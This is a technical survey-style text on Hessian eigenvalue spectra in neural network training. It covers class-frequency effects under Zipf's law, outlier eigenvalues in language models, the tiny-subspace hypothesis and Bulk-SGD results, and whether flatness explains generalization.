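ImageNet's classes are nearly equally common, but word frequencies in most languages roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most frequent word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) show how such frequencies affect the Hessian in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*.

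The analysis begins with a simple loss, $\sum_k \pi_k\,\tfrac12\|w_k\|^2$, in which class k has frequency $\pi_k$ and its own parameters $w_k$. The eigenvalues of its Hessian are the class frequencies. The most common class therefore limits the learning rate, and gradient descent fits rarer classes more slowly. With a step size of $1/\pi_1$ and Zipf frequencies, it fits the most common class in one step, but after 1,000 steps the thousandth class still has 37 percent of its initial error.

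Softmax regression, where logit k is $w_k\cdot x$, is closer to the last layer of a real network. The Hessian block for $w_k$ is the average over the data of

$$p_k(1-p_k)\,xx^\top.$$

At zero weights, the model gives every class the same probability, so all the blocks are equal regardless of class frequency. A trained model assigns a sizeable probability to class $k$ mainly on examples of class $k$, which make up a share $\pi_k$ of the data, so the block for class $k$ becomes roughly proportional to $\pi_k$. Kunstner and colleagues call this the assignment mechanism.

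The conclusion holds even though language models' next-word predictions are often uncertain. If each logit has a bias term, then wherever the gradient is zero, the average of $p_k$ over the data equals the word's frequency $\pi_k$. Since $p_k(1-p_k)$ is at most $p_k$, its average is at most $\pi_k$. A word that makes up a hundred-thousandth of the text therefore cannot have a large block unless its inputs are very large.

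In experiments with Zipf-like labels and inputs uniform between 0 and 1, the blocks were unrelated to class frequency at the start and came to follow it as Adam trained the model. Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its typical gradient size. Plain gradient descent produced the same pattern only for common classes, because it hardly learned the rare ones.

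This process can dissolve an isolated group of outliers. Suppose there are 8,192 classes and the inputs have 100 coordinates, each uniform between 0 and 1. The coordinates share a positive mean, so the average of $xx^\top$ has one eigenvalue of 25.08 and 99 of 0.083, a ratio of 301. At zero weights, the Hessian has 8,191 equal outliers, each 301 times as large as the bulk eigenvalues. After training, each block keeps its ratio of 301, but its eigenvalues shrink or grow with the frequency of its class.

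Under Zipf's law, the outlier of the 301st class is then as large as the bulk eigenvalues of the most common class. From there on, the outliers of rarer classes mix with the bulk eigenvalues of common ones. The ratios between consecutive outliers start at 2, 1.5 and 1.33 and approach 1 further down the list, so the outliers follow a power law with no clear cutoff for counting them. This calculation treats the blocks as separate, which is reasonable for the softmax model, where Kunstner and colleagues found the off-diagonal blocks to be orders of magnitude smaller than the diagonal ones.

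Class frequency affects the sharpness under squared error too, but only through the learned weights. For the fitted, balanced linear networks of Singh and colleagues, with L layers and whitened inputs of variance 1, the sharpness is

$$\lambda_{\max} = L\,\alpha_{\max}^{\,1-1/L},$$

where $\alpha_{\max}$ is the share of the largest class. With four layers, ten equally common classes give a sharpness of 0.71 and a thousand equally common classes give 0.022. If the thousand classes follow Zipf's law, the largest has a share of 13 percent and the sharpness is 0.88. By this formula a Zipf vocabulary of 8,192 words, whose most common word has a share of 10.4 percent, is only 3 percent sharper than a balanced ten-class problem. The number of rare words hardly matters.

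Singh and colleagues point out that the formula gives high sharpness for easy problems, the extreme case being a dataset in which every example belongs to one class. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, had suggested that networks reach lower peak sharpness on simpler datasets. Both claims could hold in their own settings, because the formula describes only the solution a linear network reaches, not how training gets there.

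### Hessian spectra of language models

Fine-tuned language models are the closest comparison to image classifiers because they can have just a few classes. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) reports spectra for several pretrained models during fine-tuning. The method compresses each vector to about a million numbers by random projection, which makes 1,000 Lanczos-type steps practical. RoBERTa, fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, had six outliers for three classes. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 of Vigna and Bontemps had eight outliers for ten classes.

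Six is also the largest number of nonzero eigenvalues that the group means of three classes can produce under cross-entropy (3 × 2). In Papyan's pattern, three of these would be outliers and three would be cross-class eigenvalues. The match could be a coincidence, but projecting the group means out of RoBERTa's G would show whether they produce all six.

Measurements on much larger pretrained models are too coarse to count outliers. *HessFormer* (2025) estimates the spectrum of a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, but is limited to about ten Lanczos steps, far too few for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. A common shortcut at this scale is to keep only the Hessian's diagonal blocks and ignore the interactions between them. Granziol and Juarev found that, in language models of moderate size, the resulting error was as large as the Hessian itself. Results about a single layer,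 such as the XOR theorem or the last-layer calculation for softmax regression, may therefore miss much of a language model's spectrum.

The most detailed spectrum comes from Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained a 12-layer transformer with width 1,024 and 168 million parameters on three billion tokens of web text, using Adam with batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences. The vocabulary had 8,192 tokens, which kept the embedding and unembedding layers at a realistic tenth of the parameters.

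For each spectrum they ran 1,200 Lanczos steps and re-orthogonalized the vectors at every step, which required storing about 750 gigabytes across 16 GPUs. This resolves eigenvalues down to roughly a millionth of the largest. They computed each Hessian product over ten million tokens, and repeating one spectrum with a hundred million made no significant difference. Sampling noise is therefore much less of a concern here than with the 512 images Atanasov and colleagues used.

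At batch sizes 1 and 64, the head and tail of the spectrum separated clearly at about rank 8,192, the vocabulary size. The eigenvectors of the head lay mostly in the unembedding layer, the final matrix that produces the token logits. The raw Hessian and the raw G agreed in the head, as the standard account of outliers assumes. So the rule of about one large eigenvalue per output can still hold after training in a network with thousands of outputs. With only 1,200 Lanczos steps, however, each Lanczos value deep in the spectrum represents a group of eigenvalues, so the split at 8,192 comes from a smoothed curve and is not an exact count.

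The clear split seems to conflict with the softmax calculation, where Zipf frequencies left no gap. Adam may explain part of the difference. Its stability depends on the preconditioned Hessian, in which each direction is rescaled by the same divisors as the updates. When batches are small, the gradient for a rare token is large on only a small share of steps, so its root-mean-square size, and hence Adam's divisor, is proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_k}$. Dividing a Hessian block proportional to $\pi_k$ by this divisor leaves a block proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_k}$. The table applies this scaling to the softmax example with 8,192 classes.

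| Rank of the token | Share of the text | Raw outlier | After small-batch Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.04% | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.10% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.010% | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 8,192 | 0.0013% | 0.00012 | 0.011 |

Each outlier is given as a fraction of the largest in its column. The bulk starts at 0.0033 in both columns, so the raw outliers fall into it after the 300th token, while all 8,192 rescaled outliers stay above it. The example includes only the last layer, so it can't be used to predict where the tail begins in a real model.

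At batch size 1,024 the head was no longer concentrated in the unembedding layer. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to Adam as well. With large batches the typical gradient for token k is proportional to $\pi_k$ itself, so Adam's division cancels the effect of frequency completely. They add that neural collapse would align the curvature of the unembedding layer with individual weights, which is the only kind of curvature that Adam's weight-by-weight division can fully remove. The softmax example lacks this alignment because its outliers come from a mean shared by all 100 coordinates. Large-batch Adam would make those outliers equal but leave them far above the bulk. The explanation therefore depends on the language model being close to collapse, and their spectra are only indirect evidence of that.

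Large-batch training also produced a different kind of outlier. At batch size 1,024, the preconditioned Hessian had a few extreme eigenvalues on both sides of zero, and the negative ones were much larger in magnitude. The eigenvectors of these outliers lay almost entirely in the feed-forward layers' input matrices. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is neurons that almost never fire, because their gradients are tiny and Adam therefore divides their curvature by a number close to zero. If so, the optimizer's rescaling creates these outliers, and they have no connection to the vocabulary.

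Below the head, the eigenvalues of G fell roughly as $i^{-0.96}$ with rank i, so doubling the rank nearly halves the eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of the full Hessian fell more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.65. For ranks between 100,000 and 10 million, the tail of G had the same shape at every batch size, with or without Adam's rescaling. Word frequencies are an unlikely cause of this tail, although an exponent near 1 resembles Zipf's law. The frequency argument concerns only the last layer, but the tail's eigenvectors spread over all types of layers in proportion to their parameter counts.

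The spectra changed little between the middle and the end of training, so the head did not fade. These runs cannot show whether richness matters, because every model used the same feature-learning scaling and none was lazy. Repeating the small-batch run at several values of $\gamma$, and measuring both the raw and the preconditioned spectrum, would extend to a language model the comparison that Atanasov and colleagues made for a small image network.

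## What a spread of large eigenvalues says about the loss landscape

The number of outlier eigenvalues doesn't show where training takes place or how complicated the loss landscape is, although people count outliers partly for that reason. A network with millions of parameters and only ten steep directions does not necessarily train in a ten-dimensional space where the loss is simple, and experiments that tested this idea directly contradicted it. Nor does having a hundred steep directions, or no clear number of them, establish that a network has a more complicated landscape.

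### The argument for a tiny subspace

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, argued from three observations about classifiers trained with cross-entropy:

1. The Hessian has about C large eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors span a "top subspace".
2. Soon after training begins, the gradient lies mostly in the top subspace.
3. The top subspace changes slowly, even over hundreds of steps.

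A small gradient step with step size $\eta$ lowers the loss by about $\eta\|g\|^2$, where $g$ is the gradient. If nearly all of $\|g\|^2$ comes from the top subspace, a step that uses only this part of the gradient should lower the loss by nearly as much. If the subspace also hardly moves, all of training could happen inside it. Gur-Ari and colleagues added that the loss curves upwards in all $C$ directions of the subspace, which might partly explain why gradient descent works on a non-convex loss.

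Their evidence for the first observation includes a test that was not part of the 2017 Gaussian-cluster experiments. They relabelled the MNIST digits as even or odd, so that ten clusters of images formed only two classes, and found two large eigenvalues. When they shuffled the ten digit labels at random, they still found ten. The number of large eigenvalues therefore depended on the labels rather than on the clusters in the images.

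For the second observation, they trained a fully connected network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with batches of 64 images. They computed the gradient and the Hessian on the entire training set. The share of $\|g\|^2$ in the top subspace started small and rose close to 1 early in training. For other set-ups, they measured the cosine between g and Hg, which needs less computation. If the bulk has no curvature, the square of this cosine cannot exceed the share of $\|g\|^2$ in the top subspace. The cosine averaged between 0.86 and 0.97 in the classification runs they tabulated, so under that assumption the share was at least about 74 percent.

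For the third, they compared the top subspace at one step with the top subspace at later steps. From about step 100 on, the top ten eigenvectors spanned much the same space, while the space spanned by the next ten changed quickly. When they varied the number of eigenvectors, the subspace began to be less stable beyond nine, which is C−1.

The conclusion also holds in simple problems. In the logistic regression of Ben Arous and colleagues, the weights end up almost entirely in the top subspace because the cluster centres are all there is to learn. But the alignment doesn't depend on successful training, since it also appeared in their XOR problem when training ended with a poor classifier.

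Gur-Ari and colleagues did not train a network inside the top subspace. They warned that doing so might change the spectrum or make the subspace start to move.

### Training with and without the steep directions

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment, all with squared error. Once about 95 percent of the gradient's length lay in the top subspace, they continued training in three separate runs. One used ordinary SGD, Dom-SGD kept only the part of each update in the top subspace, and Bulk-SGD removed that part and kept the rest. They recomputed the subspace at every step so that any slow drift would not affect the results.

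The loss stopped falling with Dom-SGD and in the long run rose slowly, whereas with Bulk-SGD it fell as fast as with ordinary SGD. Training was far from finished at the switch, with training accuracy at about 53 percent for the convolutional network and 69 percent for the transformer.

By the one-step argument, Bulk-SGD should have been slow. If a vector's projection onto a subspace has 95 percent of the vector's length, the perpendicular remainder has 31 percent of the length and about 10 percent of the squared length, so the loss should have fallen at about a tenth of the usual rate.

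Song and colleagues traced the alignment to the noise in SGD. When they switched from small batches to the full training set, the gradient almost immediately stopped aligning with the top subspace, and the alignment returned when they switched back. SGD and full-batch gradient descent still followed nearly the same path through parameter space.

They illustrate this with a loss in two parameters,

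$$L(x,y) = \tfrac12\,(1000x^2 + y^2),$$

where each step uses one of two "batches" whose losses are $L + 100xy$ and $L - 100xy$. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, every update multiplies x by 0.9 and then moves it by 0.01y in a random direction. The parameters never settle on the valley floor at x = 0. They jitter around it at a typical distance of 0.023y, where the gradient across the valley is 23 times as large as the gradient along it.

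The one-step argument fails in this model because the steep part of the gradient lowers the loss by $0.053y^2$ per step on average, but the second-order effect of the noisy step raises it by the same amount. Progress along the valley lowers the loss by only $0.0001y^2$ per step, about 500 times less, but nothing cancels it. At the point (0.01, 0.5), the steep direction has 99.75 percent of the squared gradient but accounts for only 29 percent of the remaining loss. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives conditions on the step size and the alignment under which steps along the steep or the flat directions lower the loss.

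Alignment can also arise without noise. When Song and colleagues trained with the full dataset at a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient was barely aligned with the top subspace until the network reached the edge of stability, where oscillations turned the gradient towards the steep directions. Confining the updates to those directions stopped progress here too, as it did with Adam and with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer designed to find flat minima.

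Momentum and Adam seem to help by moving faster along the flat directions. Song and colleagues calculated an effective learning rate by dividing each optimizer's movement along a component of the gradient by the size of that component. When momentum was added to gradient descent with a nominal rate of 0.01, the effective rate was 0.007 in the steep directions and 0.083 in the rest. Runs with higher effective rates outside the steep directions trained faster.

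Later work supports these results. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same pattern when several workers train separately and periodically average their parameters. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the steep part of each update separately from the rest. Scaling the steep part barely affected convergence speed, while scaling the rest affected it markedly.

The part of the gradient along the steep directions still keeps the parameters near the valley floor. Song and colleagues found that sharpness rose faster under Bulk-SGD, which removes this part from each update, than under ordinary SGD. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) used Bulk-SGD from the first step. Bulk-SGD often matched or beat SGD when it converged, but it frequently diverged early at larger learning rates.

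Training may still fit into a subspace much smaller than the full parameter space, but a different one from the span of the Hessian's outlier eigenvectors. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) selects directions by how strongly the trained parameters depend on the initial ones. Training worked when restricted to roughly 300 to 1,000 of the most suitable directions, depending on the type of direction. That is far more than the ten outlier directions expected for a ten-class problem, and the Hessian at a single point does not identify them.

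### From many large eigenvalues to a steeper landscape

Atanasov and colleagues found that the lazy network kept ten large eigenvalues throughout training, while many eigenvalues grew large in the rich network. A large eigenvalue corresponds to a direction in which the loss curves sharply, so feature learning seems to have increased the number of sharply curved directions from ten to many.

This claim is too strong, partly because the loss is a fixed function of the parameters when the data are fixed. Training moves the parameters to a different part of the landscape but does not change the landscape itself. The Hessian describes only the neighbourhood of one point, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the regime.

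In the one-weight, four-layer model, a lazy network with $\gamma = 10^{-5}$ changes its weight by 0.0000025 during training, and a single parabola describes the loss along the whole path. In a rich network with $\gamma = 10^4$, the weight grows from 1 to 10 and the curvature changes from −0.0012 to 0.16. The parabola fitted at the end of training gives a loss of 2.0 at a weight of 5, but the true loss there is 0.44. The eigenvalues at the end of training therefore describe the loss along the whole path of a lazy network, but only along the last part of a rich network's path.

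The size of an eigenvalue also depends on how the network is parameterized. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used the fact that multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. One can therefore multiply one layer's weights by a positive number $\alpha$ and divide the next layer's by $\alpha$ without changing the network's output. At a minimum, this divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies the second's by $\alpha^2$, so one can choose $\alpha$ to make the largest eigenvalue as large as one likes.

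Dinh and colleagues proved a similar result for many eigenvalues at once. If the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has m weights, one can push at least r−m eigenvalues above any chosen level. So a minimum with a few steep directions can represent exactly the same function as one with many.

The two-layer linear network from the discussion of weight growth shows how this affects the outliers. It has 100 inputs, ten outputs and a learned map of rank 10, and its nonzero squared singular values are all 1. The table gives its Hessian eigenvalues after multiplying the first layer by $\alpha$ and dividing the second by $\alpha$.

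| $\alpha^2$ | Largest 100 eigenvalues | Next 900 | Drop after the hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 10 | 1 percent |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | twofold |
| 10 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 101-fold |

All three rows describe the same function. Anyone counting outliers would find a hundred in the last row and none in the first.

Gradient descent rarely reaches such lopsided solutions if it starts from balanced layers. In a linear network trained with very small steps, the difference $W_1W_1^\top - W_2^\top W_2$ never changes, so balanced layers stay balanced. The objection therefore matters most when comparing networks with different architectures or starting scales, such as the lazy and rich networks.

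A uniform change of scale is easier to correct. If one writes $\theta = c\phi$ and trains $\phi$ instead, every Hessian eigenvalue becomes $c^2$ times as large, and gradient descent makes the same moves in $\theta$ if one divides the learning rate by $c^2$. The product $\eta\lambda$ of learning rate and eigenvalue stays the same, so it is the quantity to compare across networks. Gradient descent reaches its limit of stability at $\eta\lambda = 2$. The lazy and rich one-weight models have sharpnesses of $1.6\times10^{11}$ and 0.16, but each has $\eta\lambda = 2$ at its largest stable learning rate.

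Multiplying the eigenvalues by the learning rate does not undo a rescaling between layers. In the table, the balanced network can be trained with learning rates up to 1, while the other two need a rate below 0.2. Those two compute the same function as the balanced network but are harder to train, and the eigenvalues correctly reflect this difference.

Part of the rich network's spread may also come from the chosen step size, because of the ceiling at $2/\eta$.

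After these corrections, the experiment supports only the narrower claim that more than ten directions were of comparable steepness near the point where training ended, at that learning rate. Having many steep directions doesn't by itself make the landscape complicated. A quadratic bowl with a hundred equally steep directions and no others is about the easiest loss to minimize, because gradient descent with $\eta = 1/\lambda$ reaches the minimum in one step. A loss with ten steep directions and thousands of gently sloping ones is much harder to minimize, because the steep directions force small steps.

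### An effective number of steep directions

Counting eigenvalues above a gap fails when no gap exists. A common alternative is the participation ratio, which gives an effective number of steep directions from non-negative eigenvalues:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

The participation ratio of the eigenvalues, $(\sum_k \lambda_k)^2/\sum_k \lambda_k^2$, equals $(m\lambda)^2/(m\lambda^2) = m$ if m eigenvalues have the same nonzero value $\lambda$ and the others are zero. For a power law in which the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k, the top 1,000 eigenvalues give $7.49^2/1.644 \approx 34$. Multiplying every eigenvalue by the same constant does not change the ratio, so it needs no correction for the learning rate.

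| Spectrum | Eigenvalues included | $N_{\text{eff}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| ten equal, the rest zero | all | 10 |
| a hundred equal, the rest zero | all | 100 |
| power law, 1/k | top 1,000 | 34 |
| power law, 1/k | top million | 126 |
| lazy worked example (ten of 0.5005, 9,990 of 0.0005) | all | 40 |
| the same lazy example | top 20 | 10 |
| fine-tuned ResNet-50 of Vigna and Bontemps | the eight clear outliers | 4.4 |

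$N_{\text{eff}}$ depends heavily on how many eigenvalues one includes. The lazy example has ten clear outliers, but its $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 40 because thousands of tiny eigenvalues add up to half of the total curvature. A power-law spectrum has no natural cutoff.

The effective number also does not detect gaps between eigenvalues. A value of 34 could come from 34 equal eigenvalues with nothing below them or from a smooth power law with no separate group. Unequal outliers lower the effective number, which is why the eight in the ResNet-50 give only 4.4. Rescaling layers also changes it, even when the network's function stays the same. In the linear network, it is 1,000, 931 and 119 for the three rows of the earlier table.

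The effective number is still useful for tracking one network through training, as long as the number of included eigenvalues stays fixed. It could show how quickly the spectrum spreads out in the rich network of Atanasov and colleagues, but this would take more than twenty eigenvalues, because the effective number of twenty eigenvalues can't exceed 20.

### Power laws without a natural count

The power law in the table resembles measured spectra. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, plotted the 6,000 largest Hessian eigenvalues of LeNet, a small convolutional network, against their rank on logarithmic axes. After training, but not before, the points lay close to a straight line, so $\lambda_k \approx \lambda_1 k^{-s}$. The exponent s was 1.01 on MNIST and 1.10 on CIFAR-100. About ten eigenvalues deviated slightly from the line.

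The deviation of about ten eigenvalues may be what remains of the class outliers, but it is much weaker than a gap. In an exact power law with s = 1, the tenth eigenvalue is only 10 percent larger than the eleventh. The largest drop comes after the first eigenvalue, so the gap rule would give a single outlier.

Xie and colleagues tested the fit on roughly the top 1,000 eigenvalues with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest distance between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. It was 0.009 for the trained MNIST network, well under the critical value of 0.043, and 0.080 for the untrained network. The test is lenient because the critical value assumes independent samples and a distribution chosen in advance, but eigenvalues of one matrix are not independent, and Xie and colleagues estimated the exponent from the same data. Passing the test also doesn't rule out other heavy-tailed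 distributions. Gur-Ari and colleagues had found that the logarithms of the top eigenvalues on CIFAR-100 fit a Gaussian very well.

The theoretical explanation is weak. Xie and colleagues maximize the entropy of the eigenvalue distribution, subject to a constraint on the average of $\log\lambda$. Any such problem has a power law as its solution, and the argument does not determine the exponent. They also found an average exponent of about 1.05 in the vibrations of 9,166 protein molecules, so a value near 1 is not specific to classifiers.

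Meterez and colleagues found an exponent near 1 for G in a language model, but its agreement with the exponent that Xie and colleagues found may be a coincidence. Xie and colleagues measured the full Hessian, for which Meterez and colleagues found a lower exponent, and the two studies cover very different ranks.

On MNIST, increasing the batch size from 128 to 640 raised the spectrum's power-law exponent from 1.01 to 1.19, which lowers the effective number of eigenvalues among the top 1,000 from about 32 to 14. At batch sizes of 768 and above, the power law abruptly stopped fitting. Xie and colleagues conclude that trained networks without a power law usually have many similarly large eigenvalues and generalize badly.

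The rich networks of Atanasov and colleagues do not fit that rule, since they had many large eigenvalues and still generalized well. The set-ups differ in ways that could matter, since Xie and colleagues raised the batch size on a fixed dataset, while the richness experiment used each image only once. A spread of large eigenvalues could be a sign of poor training in Xie and colleagues' experiment and of feature learning in the richness experiment.

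### Flatness and generalization

The idea that flat minima generalize better dates from the 1990s. The reasoning is that if the loss stays low when the parameters change slightly, the solution does not depend on their exact values and is less likely to have memorized quirks of the training set. Consistent with this, Xie and colleagues found that networks with smaller exponents had a smaller top eigenvalue, a smaller trace and better test performance.

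Dinh and colleagues accept that minima that generalize well have tended to be flatter in experiments. Their objection is to using flatness as the explanation. They examined common definitions for ReLU networks and found that each breaks down under layer rescaling:

- The region of low loss around any minimum has infinite volume, so by this definition all minima are equally flat.
- The largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian can be arbitrarily large for the same function.
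- So can the worst loss within a small ball around the minimum, up to at least that of the best constant output.

Rescaling a network's weights can change the Hessian's eigenvalues without changing test accuracy, so the eigenvalues alone cannot determine test accuracy. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) estimates the volumes of minima and argues that sharp minima can also generalize.

In the richness experiment, the final sharpness falls as $\gamma$ grows, while test accuracy stays level or improves. This is weak evidence that flatter minima generalize better, because the scale of the output accounts for the fall, and the rich networks are still about as sharp as their learning rate allows. Atanasov and colleagues also note that earlier studies, which reused a fixed training set, found worse performance at large $\gamma$. The relationship between curvature and generalization therefore depends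 on the training data as well as on the parameterization.

A flatness measure can still be useful for comparing runs that share an architecture, an initialization scale and a dataset. But neither the number nor the size of the large eigenvalues is a sound basis for comparing, say, a lazy network with a rich one.

### Methods that keep only about C directions

Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested a version of Newton's method that reduces computation by inverting the Hessian only within the top subspace. The experiments of Song and colleagues suggest that it would help little. In the two-parameter valley, such a step moves x straight to the valley floor but leaves y unchanged, and further progress requires changing y.

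Several newer methods damp or remove the steep directions. *BSFA* scales the part of the update along these directions separately from the rest. *DOME* (2025) removes the directions in which gradients vary most between examples. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, this did not slow training, and it gave a slightly lower loss and higher accuracy at a given step. Under cross-entropy, the number of directions to remove was on the order of C² rather than C, where C is the number of classes.

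Choosing C directions is safest when a gap follows the C-th eigenvalue, because without one the top subspace is poorly defined. The Davis–Kahan theorem bounds how far an eigenvector can turn when the matrix changes slightly, and the bound grows as the eigenvalue gets closer to its neighbours. For a power law with exponent s near 1, Xie and colleagues calculate a bound 10,000 times looser for the thousandth eigenvector than for the tenth. If a hundred eigenvalues are equal, any ten perpendicular directions in their span are an equally valid "top ten", so the result depends on the algorithm's random starting vector. Those ten would contain a tenth of the large curvature, whereas the top ten of 1,000 eigenvalues that follow a 1/k power law contain 39 percent of the total.

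*A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) uses the gradient to choose the directions instead of fixing their number in advance. It ranks Hessian eigenvectors by how much of the squared gradient lies along each, and keeps the smallest set whose combined share reaches a chosen threshold. This suits networks trained to satisfy differential equations, which have no classes to count. But under noisy training the rule can pick the wrong directions. At the point (0.01, 0.5) in the valley, a threshold of 99 percent selects only the steep direction. Computing the gradient on all the data does not help, because the noise has already moved the parameters off the valley floor.

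Keeping about C directions can work when the aim is to adjust a trained classifier instead of training it. Vigna and Bontemps moved their ResNet-50 along its nine leading eigenvectors to even out accuracy between classes. The weakest class, cats, gained 7.5 percentage points, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points. When they took 20 steps perpendicular to those eigenvectors, the loss changed by less than 0.001. They suggest that the information separating the classes is concentrated in nine directions.

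That second test shows only that the tested directions were flat. Among 23.6 million parameters, a random direction has almost no component along any particular useful direction. Bulk-SGD lowered the loss through directions outside the top subspace, so useful directions can exist there. The success of the adjustment also depends on the gap in this network's spectrum. In a network with a hundred similar eigenvalues, choosing nine would be arbitrary, and the other 91 could matter just as much to the balance between classes.
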